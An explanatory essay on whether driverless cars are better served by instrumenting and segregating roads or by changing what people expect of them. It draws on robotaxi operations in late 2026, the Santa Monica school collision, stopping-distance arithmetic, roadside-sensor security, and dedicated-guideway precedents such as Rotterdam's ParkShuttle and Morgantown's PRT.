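# Self-driving cars as a sociotechnical problem: changing the roads or changing what people expect

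## What a driverless car needs from the road and from other people

A driverless car drives with no human responsible at the wheel, within limits its operator sets. One that carries paying passengers is called a robotaxi. Cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) send data to an onboard computer, which works out what is around the car, predicts where each thing will move next and steers accordingly. As of late 2026, several companies run robotaxis as an everyday service in American, Chinese and Gulf cities.

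The definition leaves out driver assistance, where software steers but a person in the seat must keep watch and handle whatever the software cannot. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay on how governments should handle the technology, describes the death of Joshua Brown in May 2016. His Tesla, steered by the company's Autopilot software, was going 74 mph when it hit a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 and a half minutes of the trip, and Brown's hands were off the wheel for 37 of them. Federal investigators found that the software had not detected the truck, but they could not establish why. Brown's car depended on a person who was probably not looking. A driverless car has nobody in that role, so any help it needs has to come from outside the car.

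### One car at one junction

Take a robotaxi with a passenger aboard, coming up to an ordinary American crossroads with traffic lights, where its route turns left.

Long before the car arrived, the operator's staff drove these streets and mapped the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and the position of each traffic light. The software matches sensor readings against this map to locate the car to within a fraction of a lane's width. Companies differ in how much they rely on such maps. According to an investment bank's research note cited by 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on high-precision maps and lidar, while Tesla relies on light maps and cameras. Zhou Guang, who heads the Chinese developer DeepRoute.ai, argues in the same article that self-driving cannot rely on such prior information for long and that better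 models will have to replace it.

Self-driving cars can also need clear lane markings. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* retells, as a joke that points to a real expense, a story from the 2015 Los Angeles Auto Show. A Volvo executive, Lex Kerssemakers, took the city's mayor out in a prototype self-driving car, which lost its way. "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" he told the mayor. That prototype is now old, and a detailed map makes worn paint less of a problem because it still holds the lane's position after the line has faded. But the map becomes wrong when a road crew shifts the lanes overnight, so the operator relies less on fresh paint but has to keep the map up to date.

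A driverless car needs traffic lights that work and that its cameras can see. American drivers generally treat a dead signal as a stop sign and take turns, nodding and edging forward to settle who goes next. Software can follow the same rule, but it has more trouble with the gestures. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), some of Waymo's cars stopped where they were when a power cut darkened San Francisco's signals in December 2025. A signal could also send its colour, and the seconds left until it changes, to the car by radio. Engineers call this vehicle-to-infrastructure communication, or V2I, which covers messages between a vehicle and roadside equipment or a traffic authority. The wider term V2X also covers messages to other vehicles and road users. The robotaxi at this junction receives no such messages, so it relies on its cameras to read the light.

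To turn left, a driverless car must cross oncoming traffic. Its software has to predict whether an approaching pickup will stop for the amber light and whether a pedestrian on the far kerb is about to step out. Those predictions work because people mostly keep to their lanes, stop at red and cross where others cross. When people do something the designers did not allow for, engineers call it an edge case. The essay's examples include a driver going the wrong way on a freeway, a street entertainer and an attempted carjacking.

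When a police officer in the middle of a junction waves traffic through a red light, a human driver understands at once that the officer overrides the signal. A driverless car's software has to recognise that this pedestrian is an officer, work out which lane the wave is for, and then break a rule it otherwise follows. The officer can't catch a driver's eye or shout to one through the window, because the car has no driver.

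If the software cannot interpret the scene, the car can stop and send a request for remote assistance to an office, where a person looks at the camera images and answers. The assistant confirms what is going on or suggests a path, and the software on board continues to drive. In remote driving, by contrast, someone miles away works the steering and brakes.

Remote staff routinely help driverless cars. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, about four times per hundred rides, or about once every 200 miles. The data come from the state's utilities regulator, which also licenses robotaxi services. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although the fleet drove 18% further, much of it with nobody aboard, so the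 remote team's work grows with the distance driven, whether or not the cars carry passengers. The count treats a quick confirmation the same as a long stall, so it is a fair guide to how often the cars need human help but a poor guide to how much help they need.

Requests travel over a phone network to the company's servers, and those can fail as well. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, stranding passengers. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) attributes this to a failure in the company's cloud system. One passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and the passenger needed more than twenty calls to reach customer service. Customer service told another passenger that the network was at fault. FintecDaily reports that Baidu had not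 published the cause as of early September.

When a driverless car gets stuck and remote staff can't free it, someone has to retrieve it in person. Wang Haojun, the finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told 刘's newspaper that outsiders focus on the price of the vehicle and its driving system and overlook the running costs, which he said include network data, ground crews, remote operators, charging, insurance, maintenance and parking.

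### Limits, and who controls them

Operators reduce the number of hard cases by choosing where their cars drive. A driverless car's operating domain, which the industry calls its "operational design domain", is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather conditions the company designs it for. Passengers see it most clearly as a boundary on their phone's map, and the car won't take them past it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the October 2026 expansion added the zoo to Nashville's service area and extended the Los Angeles service to Torrance.

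A driverless car's operating domain can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 and began to put them back at the end of July, more than two months later. By Hubbard's calculation, its California rides averaged about 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September. He thinks the pause lines up with the dip, though the data cannot prove that the pause caused it.

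A sociotechnical problem is one whose solution depends on people, institutions and physical surroundings as well as on the machine. At the junction, the robotaxi company controls its map, its remote staff and its operating domain. A city or state department paints the lanes and times the lights, an electric utility powers them, a phone company carries the requests, and the officer answers to a police department. No organisation directs the other drivers or the woman on the kerb. People therefore have some choice about where to fix a failure there. If a lane line is worn, the department can repaint it at taxpayers' expense, or the company can pay for a new map or better vision software.

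There is a precedent for changing streets to suit cars. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* cites the historian Peter Norton's account of the 1920s, when the American car industry argued that the benefits of motoring justified rebuilding cities around it. Planners reorganised streets in favour of cars, the American Automobile Association led efforts to teach schoolchildren new road safety rules, and people who kept crossing wherever they liked became "jaywalkers". The essay predicts that driverless cars will likewise mean "changing the world as well as the car". The parallel is limited, because companies in the 2020s promote their driverless cars as able to share streets as they are, and on many streets the cars already do. Still, the history shows that roads and habits can both change a great deal for a machine within a couple of decades, and that its makers will push for those changes.

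### Change the road, or change what people expect

Self-driving cars still can't do everything that driving on streets requires. Better software narrows this gap every year, and the rest can be closed by changing the roads or changing what people expect.

One approach is to adapt the road. The cheapest changes are clearer paint and signs. A more expensive option is to instrument the road with sensors, transmitters or data feeds that send information to vehicles. A traffic light can broadcast its colour, for example, and a feed from the roadworks department can report shifted lanes before any car arrives. More expensive still is a dedicated corridor, a lane, guideway or street from which the authorities keep most other traffic out. A car there no longer has to predict what an oncoming pickup or a woman on the kerb will do. The essay predicts a very strong temptation to simplify streets in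 this way, and it warns city planners not to let the technology dictate their decisions.

The other way is to leave the road alone and change expectations. This phrase covers two quite different things, which people often run together.

One thing a driverless car needs from other people is tolerance of failure. The usual standard is the human-level failure rate, meaning as many crashes of a given severity per mile as human drivers have on comparable roads. To apply it, an analyst divides a fleet's crashes by its miles and compares the result with the same figure for human drivers, called the human benchmark. Severity matters because scrapes vastly outnumber deaths, and a fleet might do well on one and badly on the other. The roads must be comparable because a mile of freeway and a mile of downtown carry different risks, and a robotaxi's operating domain may include more of one than the other.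 The miles should also be rider-only miles, driven with no human driver or safety operator in the car, because a safety operator may brake in time to prevent a crash that the software was about to cause. Waymo bases much of its public case on this kind of comparison.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued bluntly for tolerating crashes when he told a critical journalist to "do the bloody math". Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, he wrote, and Autopilot would have saved about half of them if it had been universally available. The passage quoted in the essay doesn't show how he reached that estimate, and Autopilot was driver assistance, not a driverless system. But the argument doesn't depend on his estimate. On this view, the machine's remaining crashes are acceptable as long as it crashes less than people do.

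People can also make up for what a driverless car lacks by changing how they behave. Pedestrians stop relying on a glance before stepping out, van drivers stop double-parking on streets the robotaxis use, and police officers learn a procedure for moving a car with no driver. Jaywalking rules were a similar change. Changing people's habits is more like rebuilding the road than tolerating the car, but it doesn't appear in any public budget.

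The distinction between tolerating a driverless car's failures and changing one's behaviour around it matters for fairness, because the two fall on different people. A regulator or a jury can decide how much failure to tolerate, and a rider accepts some of it by getting in. The pedestrian who now has to wait at the kerb may never have ridden in a robotaxi or had any say in its arrival. The distinction also matters for measuring safety. If people learn to keep clear of driverless cars, crashes will fall even if the software doesn't improve. If they learn that the cars always give way, they may step out more boldly, and the software will have to handle harder conditions than those its makers tested it in.

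### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo has the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It reached 14 cities at the start of September with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The company does not publish fleet sizes by city. Bloomberg's estimates, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, range from more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco to a few dozen in Denver, with more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Some of the newer cities began with limited access, but on 14 October Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. In California alone, the service completed 1.53 million rides in September.

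Tesla is growing faster from a much smaller base. On 17 November the Texas register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, but IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) notes that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by 29 November riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 two-seat Cybercabs registered in the state, so many evidently were not carrying passengers. A crowd-sourced tracker cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts Tesla's whole working fleet at a little over 1,300, mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, runs in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start it in Miami on 10 December.

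The ten million miles in Kothari's headline are hard to interpret. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Either the fleet drove another nine million in three months or the new total includes miles with a supervisor aboard, and Tesla has not said which. Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a purpose-built vehicle that can drive in either direction. It offers driverless rides in Las Vegas and has signed a deal to carry spectators to the city's Formula 1 race from 2027. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, notes that the race site will have a pickup and drop-off area set aside for autonomous vehicles, which is a small example of changing a site to suit the cars.

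The Wuhan stoppage set back the whole industry in China. The authorities froze new robotaxi permits for months and lifted the freeze only in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, in outlying districts with simpler roads and lighter traffic than the centre. The service kept growing elsewhere. Baidu reported in its third-quarter results that driverless orders in Shenzhen were up about 170% on the previous quarter and that Apollo Go had a "footprint" of 30 cities (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

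Chinese operators are also expanding in the Gulf. Apollo Go began commercial service in Dubai in March and has since doubled its fleet there. WeRide has more than 200 autonomous taxis across the Middle East, and Pony.ai planned to open in Dubai before the end of the year, according to Xia's *Letter from Mideast* (2026). A Baidu manager told Xia that modern infrastructure, efficient regulation and strong demand helped companies move quickly in the Emirates.

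Baidu's 30 cities include some where its Apollo Go cars are still being tested. In Hong Kong, the tests run without drivers on the airport island. In London, the cars still carry safety staff, and EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that public rides still need regulators' approval and have no confirmed launch date.

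## The case for putting sensors and signals in the road

A driverless car can't see through a parked van, however good its software becomes. A camera on a lamp post can see behind the van, and a radio next to it can send the car the position of anyone standing there. People who favour instrumented roads start from the fact that a car's own sensors can't detect everything it needs to know.

Toyota has made the most ambitious version of this argument. In October 2024, Toyota and the Japanese telecoms company NTT announced a joint programme, with an expected investment of 500 billion yen by 2030, to create a society with no traffic accidents. They argued that better cars alone would not achieve this and that it also required "an infrastructure-cooperative approach that constantly connects people, mobility and infrastructure". One of their main aims was to prevent collisions at blind intersections.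 Human drivers sometimes hit people who run out from behind vans, and a driverless fleet that did so equally often would still meet a human-level standard, but a company aiming for zero accidents has to try to prevent those collisions too.

*Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota also demonstrated technology that combines onboard systems with cloud data, sensors and communications at an October trade show near Tokyo. Chiang sees this as a strategic choice to go beyond AI in the vehicle alone. There is less sign that carmakers agree on this approach in *Japan Mobility Show Bizweek 2026未来モビリティ会議で活発な議論 両会長対談も* (2026), an account of the show's panels by JAMA, the manufacturers' association. Executives talked mostly about AI, driver shortages and cooperation between companies, and mentioned infrastructure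 in passing. For example, Satyakam Arya, the president of the truck maker Hino, said that linking technology, people and infrastructure was the key to keeping freight moving.

Toyota also plans to build cars for a service that doesn't use roadside sensors. On 30 October Toyota (2026) announced that its Takaoka plant would assemble electric cars with Waymo's hardware already fitted, for testing in Japan from 2027. Executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima said in the release that Toyota would "in parallel" keep exploring how links with traffic infrastructure could make roads "safer still". This fits the 2024 position if roadside equipment is meant to prevent the last accidents, but it is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that driverless cars can't work without that equipment.

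Japan's transport ministry is preparing both cars and roads for automated driving. Takeshita, an official in its road bureau, lists seven measures that the ministry published in June in DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026). The first promotes AI-driven cars that still need a supervising driver. The second includes technical standards for roadside equipment that communicates with vehicles, and guidelines for laying out road space. Takeshita concedes that Japan, unlike the United States and China, has yet to turn driverless services into a business, partly because the public is highly concerned about safety. Sakaguchi, an engineering professor in Tokyo, goes further in DIGITAL X's *日本の自動運転の夜明け、クルマの自動化から交通社会の知能化へ【第1回】* (2026), arguing that Japan's social problems call for making roads, communications and institutions intelligent, as well as cars.

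Chinese planners call their version "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Part of their argument is that it shares costs. One set of sensors at a junction can serve every equipped car that passes, so each car might carry fewer of its own, and the city gets traffic data from the same equipment. A cloud platform pools the data from cars and roads, which lets a traffic authority manage traffic across a whole district.

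Egis, a French company that designs and operates roads, makes the case for equipping Europe's motorways. It argues that carmakers' prototypes can't detect anything more than 200 or 300 metres away, a distance that a car at 130 km/h covers in five to eight seconds. Egis considers this too short to react to a stationary vehicle or roadworks. But on a dry road, a car at that speed that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², stops in about 100 metres. If a wet surface halves its braking, it needs about 194 metres, nearly all of the shorter range. To slow gently, at 2 m/s², it needs more than 330. Earlier notice would therefore make braking more comfortable, smooth traffic and add a safety margin in bad weather. These are real benefits, but smaller than the one Egis claims. Egis also has a commercial interest, since it sells the engineering it recommends.

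### From fresh paint to object lists

The cheapest measures also help human drivers. Egis counts the road surface, markings and signs among the basics a road provides for vehicles. Better paint requires no radio or agreement with a carmaker, and repainting a junction for robotaxis also helps a tired driver in the rain. But permanent markings can't warn of temporary conditions, which account for much of what a driverless car is unprepared for.

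Highway authorities report temporary changes through a data feed. When a crew closes a lane, the authority updates a file with where the closure starts and ends, the lanes affected, the hours and the temporary speed limit. Cars download the file long before they reach the closure, so a delay of a few seconds does no harm.

Waymo's second withdrawal from freeways in 2026 shows why an operator might want such a feed. California ordered the company off the state's freeways in November. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo said the stoppage came after "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Weaver (2026) reports in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* that the company then suspended these rides in all its markets. Whether a feed would have helped depends on what the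 cars got wrong. It would help a lot if they didn't know about a closure, but much less if they knew about it and misread the cones. The feed also has to be accurate, and a crew that finishes early or moves the cones during the night may forget to update it.

Connecting traffic lights costs more, because each junction needs a transmitter. The light's controller already holds the timing, so the transmitter only has to send the colour, the countdown and a small map of which lanes each light governs. A car stuck behind a truck or facing a low sun then gets the colour without seeing the lamp. It can also adjust its speed to arrive on green, a use Egis anticipates. The countdown is less dependable than the colour, since many controllers change their timing when a pedestrian presses the button or a bus approaches. A transmitter without a battery also stops working in a power cut, so it would not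 have helped at the San Francisco junctions where the lights went out in December 2025.

Roadside cameras, radar and lidar cost even more, though many highway authorities already own cameras. Georgia's transport department is testing software that detects crashes, stalled vehicles and wrong-way drivers in images from its statewide camera network, according to *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026). The department wants the software for its own traffic managers, and sending the detections to vehicles would be a further step.

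The most expensive option adds a computer at each site. Raw video would overload the radio link, so the computer turns it into an object list, with the type, position, speed and direction of every road user in view. Engineers call this edge computing because it happens near the sensor rather than in a distant data centre. A car that merges the list with its own detections is using cooperative perception.

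### One message, from the pole to the brakes

Suppose a lidar on a pole scans the street ten times a second. A pedestrian walks behind a parked van, out of sight of an approaching car. The delays below are round figures for illustration.

The scan takes 0.1 seconds. The roadside computer takes another 0.1 seconds to pick out the pedestrian and estimate her speed from earlier scans. It may then wait up to 0.1 seconds for the next broadcast. Radio transmission and a security check add perhaps 0.02 seconds, so the position the car receives is up to 0.32 seconds old. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves about 45 centimetres and a car at 50 km/h moves more than four metres. Each entry in the list therefore carries a timestamp, and the receiving car projects the object's position forward to the present. This works well when the object is moving steadily, but badly when its speed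 changes suddenly, as when a child starts to run.

Roadside sensors can also introduce position errors. The roadside computer reports the pedestrian's position on a map, and the car has to work out its own position on the same map. If the two positions are each wrong by half a metre in opposite directions, the car places the pedestrian a metre from where she really is. That is enough to make someone on the kerb appear to be in the lane, or the reverse. A car's own sensors avoid part of this problem because they measure the pedestrian's distance from the car directly.

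The car also has to verify who sent the message. The roadside unit attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the car checks it against a certificate from an authority the carmaker trusts. The timestamp and location protect against someone recording a genuine message and replaying it later or on another street.

Sometimes no message arrives from the roadside unit because a truck blocks the radio signal, lightning has disabled the unit, or the city has not paid to repair it. The car must then rely on its own sensors and drive at a speed that is safe with those alone. Engineers call this the fallback, and much of a roadside sensor's value depends on it.

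### The pedestrian behind the van

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. If a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it covers 2.8 metres before it starts braking and 13.8 metres while braking, about 16.6 metres in total.

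A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. By the time the car starts braking, she is 7.2 metres away, and it hits her at about 35 km/h. Better software can't do much about this, because even with a reaction time of zero the car would need 13.8 metres to stop.

If a roadside sensor warns the car 0.9 seconds before the pedestrian comes into view, the car gains 12.5 metres, the distance it covers in that time. It then has 22.5 metres in which to stop, and it stops almost six metres short of her. A warning of just under half a second would have been enough. Proponents of instrumented roads can fairly say that no sensor on the car could have given that warning.

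But the car could also have driven more slowly. At about 38 km/h, it stops within 10 metres without help from the road. A careful human driver slows down on a street lined with parked vans, and a company can program its cars to do the same. On this view, the roadside sensor lets the car drive faster without being less safe.

The strength of that reply depends on how close to the car the pedestrian steps out. The table uses the same reaction time and braking rate throughout.

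| Distance at which she appears | Result at 50 km/h with no warning | Result at 50 km/h with 0.9 s of warning | Highest speed that avoids her with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | hit at about 35 km/h | stops 5.9 m short | about 38 km/h |
| 5 m | hit at about 46 km/h | stops 0.9 m short | about 25 km/h |
| 3 m | hit at nearly 50 km/h | hit at about 14 km/h | about 19 km/h |

Slowing to 38 km/h adds 23 seconds over a kilometre of parked vehicles, which most passengers would hardly notice. Slowing to 25 km/h doubles the travel time, which would matter to a bus company or an ambulance service. The case for the sensor is therefore strongest on busy streets where people step out very close in front of cars and speed matters a lot, and it is weak on quiet residential streets.

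The example also assumes that the roadside computer can predict that the pedestrian will step out. With a message delay of 0.32 seconds, a warning that arrives 0.9 seconds early has to use a scan taken about 1.2 seconds early. At a walking pace, she is then still 1.7 metres short of the point where the car could see her. Most people who stand between parked vehicles aren't about to walk into traffic. If a thousand stay put for every one who steps out, and the software judges 99% of the thousand correctly, it will still raise ten false alarms for each real one. A car can sensibly respond to a doubtful warning by easing off instead of braking hard, but it then loses some of the speed that the sensor was meant to allow.

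### What hid the child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

Federal agencies have given different accounts of what hid her. When NHTSA (2026), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days later, it wrote that she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of the crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), was published in March and draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. It describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, went round to its front and ran across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The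 Suburban stood between her and the robotaxi, which was coming the other way.

The later account rests on video and is probably the better one. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a city can tow double-parked cars but can't clear away a queue at a stop sign. A sensor high on a pole might have had a clear view over the queue.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind "a tall SUV" and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. By the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the human and the car brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², those figures imply that the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. That difference is plausible, and it made the collision much milder. But the comparison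 doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around.

Waymo's speeds allow a rough check of both remedies. At a steady braking rate, the distance a car travels while braking is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 is a drop of 289 minus 36, or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a drop of only 225. If the girl had appeared at the same distance, a robotaxi going 15 mph and braking at the same rate would have stopped before reaching her.

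The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph. Moving a sign up the street might therefore have been enough, if the car had kept to the new limit. A rule in Waymo's software to keep to 15 mph around schools at drop-off time, regardless of the posted limit, might also have been enough.

An earlier warning could have worked too. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about half a metre more to stop, and at 17 mph it covers that distance in less than a tenth of a second. The school's camera was already recording the street, but an ordinary security camera can't send its footage to a passing car. It would have needed software to detect the girl behind the Suburban and predict her run. It would also have needed a fast link to the car, because a running child covers about a metre in the third of a second that the message might take.

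A crosswalk and a crossing guard were already in place to prevent such a collision, but Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed away from both, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account. Based on the published figures, though, a slightly slower car would have avoided the collision without new equipment, so the case supports the argument against roadside sensors more than the argument for them.

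### Trials on an expressway, and a harder test in town

The Japanese ministry's June measures include starting a trial on the Tohoku Expressway, north of Tokyo, as part of its plans for driverless trucks. Takeshita lists two functions, merging support and look-ahead support.

Merging is a good use for a roadside sensor. Suppose a truck takes ten seconds to come down a ramp. Traffic on the main road at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in that time, so when the truck starts down the ramp, the gap it will join is still far upstream, often round a bend or behind a noise barrier. A roadside radar can measure the gap, and the truck can set its speed to meet it. Predicting where the gap will be is fairly easy, because vehicles on an expressway rarely do anything sudden in ten seconds. If the message fails, the truck has to find a gap with its own sensors and may need to slow down on the ramp. Roadside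 sensors can also provide look-ahead support, which warns a truck of trouble beyond its own sensors' range. A loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car, so the earlier motorway arithmetic makes a stronger case for roadside sensors when applied to trucks.

Cooperative perception in a city needs a more demanding trial. Engineers would have to send the same car past the same blocked view many times, with the roadside messages on and off, and record how early it detected a hidden dummy and how often it braked when no one was there. They would also have to delay some messages and drop others, since success with a perfect link proves little. The fairest comparison would add a third set of runs with no messages and a lower speed near the parked vehicles. Otherwise, the trial might show only that the sensor is safer than driving too fast for the available view, which already follows from the stopping-distance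 formula.

### Hacked equipment and false messages

Road equipment is already a target for hackers, even if it doesn't yet send anything to driverless cars. Georgia's network includes cameras, sensors, electronic message boards and the small industrial computers that raise and lower gates on reversible lanes, where traffic changes direction with the time of day. According to gHale's article, researchers at Georgia Tech began working with the state in December 2025 to protect these systems. They use a simulated copy of the network to learn how the gate controllers normally behave, so that software can flag unusual behavior. Teague Buchanan, of the state's transport department, worries about people who want to "create mass disruption" by taking over a statewide system.

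Today, a driver who sees a hijacked message board can look at the road and ignore the board. But if a roadside unit can influence a car's speed or braking, anyone who hijacks the unit gains some control over the car.

Digital signatures stop a stranger with a radio from posing as a traffic light. They don't help if someone breaks into a genuine roadside unit, because its messages still carry a valid signature, or if someone fools the sensor, for instance with a cardboard figure that the software takes for a pedestrian. Authorities can cancel a compromised unit's certificate, but they first have to notice the break-in and then notify every car. Someone who only wants to cause trouble can jam the radio channel, which forces cars to rely on their own sensors.

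Roadside equipment gets harder to protect from attackers as it ages. Egis puts the development cycle at about ten years for infrastructure, two for cars and a few months for some vehicle software. Egis mentions this difference as an obstacle to cooperation, but it is also a security problem, because attackers can study a roadside unit for years and the city has to keep paying someone to patch it.

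Cars can guard against false messages by checking them against their own sensors. If the radio reports a green light but the camera detects red, the car treats the light as red. If a roadside unit reports a pedestrian in plain view of the car's lidar and the lidar detects nobody, the car can discount the report. But the car can't check a report of a pedestrian who is hidden from its sensors.

Designers can limit the damage from false messages by allowing a message to make the car more cautious but never less. A false report of a pedestrian then causes needless braking, which can lead to a rear-end crash or a jam but seldom to anything worse. A false report that nobody is behind a van has no effect, because the car would slow down anyway.

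That rule is attractive for safety, but it takes away most of the extra speed the sensor was supposed to allow. To pass the van at 50 km/h instead of 38, the car has to rely on a report that nobody is there. If a hacker has forged the report, or the roadside lidar has missed a child, the car hits someone at 35 km/h, as in the first row of the table. A city that wants the extra speed therefore needs roadside sensors that almost never miss a person, and it has to keep them that reliable for as long as they are in use.

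## The case for giving automated vehicles their own corridors

A lidar on a lamp post can detect a pedestrian behind a van, but the car still has to rely on the lidar's data. A dedicated corridor keeps both the van and the pedestrian out of the car's path, so the software has far less to predict.

On a closed track, the control system has data on what kinds of vehicle are present, how fast each may go and where each one entered. Driverless metros have relied on this for decades. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks responds to a suggestion that pedestrians should adapt to self-driving cars. He points out that airport trains have glass walls and doors between the platform and the track, and that the track runs above or below every other route. He thinks people are more likely to confine self-driving cars to set areas than to accept poor safety from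 them.

One reader objected that London's Docklands Light Railway runs driverless trains from open platforms. Brooks answered that every train carries an employee who controls the doors. He added that on Tokyo's Yurikamome line, a person watches the platform at the only station without glass walls. Vancouver's trains carry no staff, but the system has attendants, its own police force and an average of 23 monitored cameras per station. Metros are therefore a good precedent for running vehicles without drivers, but a weaker one for running a service without staff.

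### Railway methods on asphalt

The ParkShuttle, near Rotterdam, applies the same methods to small buses that run between a metro station and the Rivium business park. *Driverless electric vehicles at Businesspark Rivium near Rotterdam (the Netherlands)* (Boersma, Mica and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that began running in 2005. Its lane was 1.8 km long. Magnets in the asphalt every four metres guided the shuttles, and barriers held back crossing traffic. The top speed was 32 km/h.

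The control system divides the lane into sections and lets a shuttle into the next section only when that section is free. A shuttle that loses contact gets no permission to continue and stops at the end of its current section. The software never has to predict what another driver intends to do.

The shuttles use laser scanners to detect anything that gets onto the lane anyway. The first shuttles stopped for pigeons and windblown newspapers, so the engineers added a second scanner and adjusted the settings, assuming that birds would fly away. People were a problem less often, though skaters liked the smooth asphalt and cyclists used the overpass as a shortcut. When a shuttle detects someone, it brakes and sounds its horn, and an operator can talk to the person over an intercom or walk over.

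In December 2005, two shuttles collided. One had lost contact and stopped on a single-lane overpass. The operator manually released that section twice, which let shuttles in from both ends. The bridge's curve did not match its specification, and the scanners detected the other vehicle too late. Both shuttles were empty, but the service did not resume until September 2008. Connexxion, which ran the service, and the shuttles' maker changed the software, improved the radio coverage and retrained staff, and Boersma and colleagues report no accidents after that. The people who build and run a closed lane can still make mistakes, but those mistakes are easier to trace and correct than the habits of a whole city's pedestrians.

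Some developers of self-driving cars see the appeal of separate roads. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on about 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others. One interviewee said engineers had long had well-constrained versions of the problem: "We call those monorails." Another thought self-driving belonged only where pedestrians are not allowed. A developer who disagreed called segregated roads "running away from the problem instead of solving it".

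An interviewee who worked on low-speed shuttles said their shuttles stopped and waited whenever something unexpected happened. That is reasonable in a closed lane, where a stopped shuttle delays only the shuttles behind it. In ordinary traffic, a stopped vehicle can block a street, as Apollo Go's cars did in Wuhan.

### From a mountain guideway to a downtown street

The longest record comes from Morgantown, West Virginia, where the state university has run driverless electric cars on their own guideway since 1975. A passenger chooses one of five stations, and the car goes there without stopping at the others. *WVU PRT Redefining Mobility* (Solomon, 2016) puts the cost at $125 million in 1970s money for 4.5 miles and the capacity at 6,700 passengers an hour. WV Explorer (2020) reports that the system opened three years late and cost up to four times the estimate. It now carries about 12,000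 riders a day and has provided more than 100 million trips, according to WVU Today's *WVU celebrates 5 decades of people-moving PRT* (2025).

West Virginia University's PRT has a very good safety record. Solomon, who ran the university's transport department, counted 84 million passengers without an accident by February 2016. That November two cars collided, and two people needed treatment for minor injuries. In February 2020 a rock slide fell onto the neighbouring road, and a piece of rock hit a car on the track. WVU Today's *PRT back to normal Wednesday as long-term solutions being sought* (2020) announced that service to every station would resume nine days after the slide.

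The equipment has aged less well. In 2016 Solomon described a reliability rate of around 90% as unsatisfactory. Boeing had built the system and left, and spare parts were disappearing from the market. The university planned to spend about $102 million on modernising it, and by 2025 reliability was regularly above 98%. The owner of a one-of-a-kind guideway has to pay engineers to redesign it as it ages, whereas a bus company can buy other buses.

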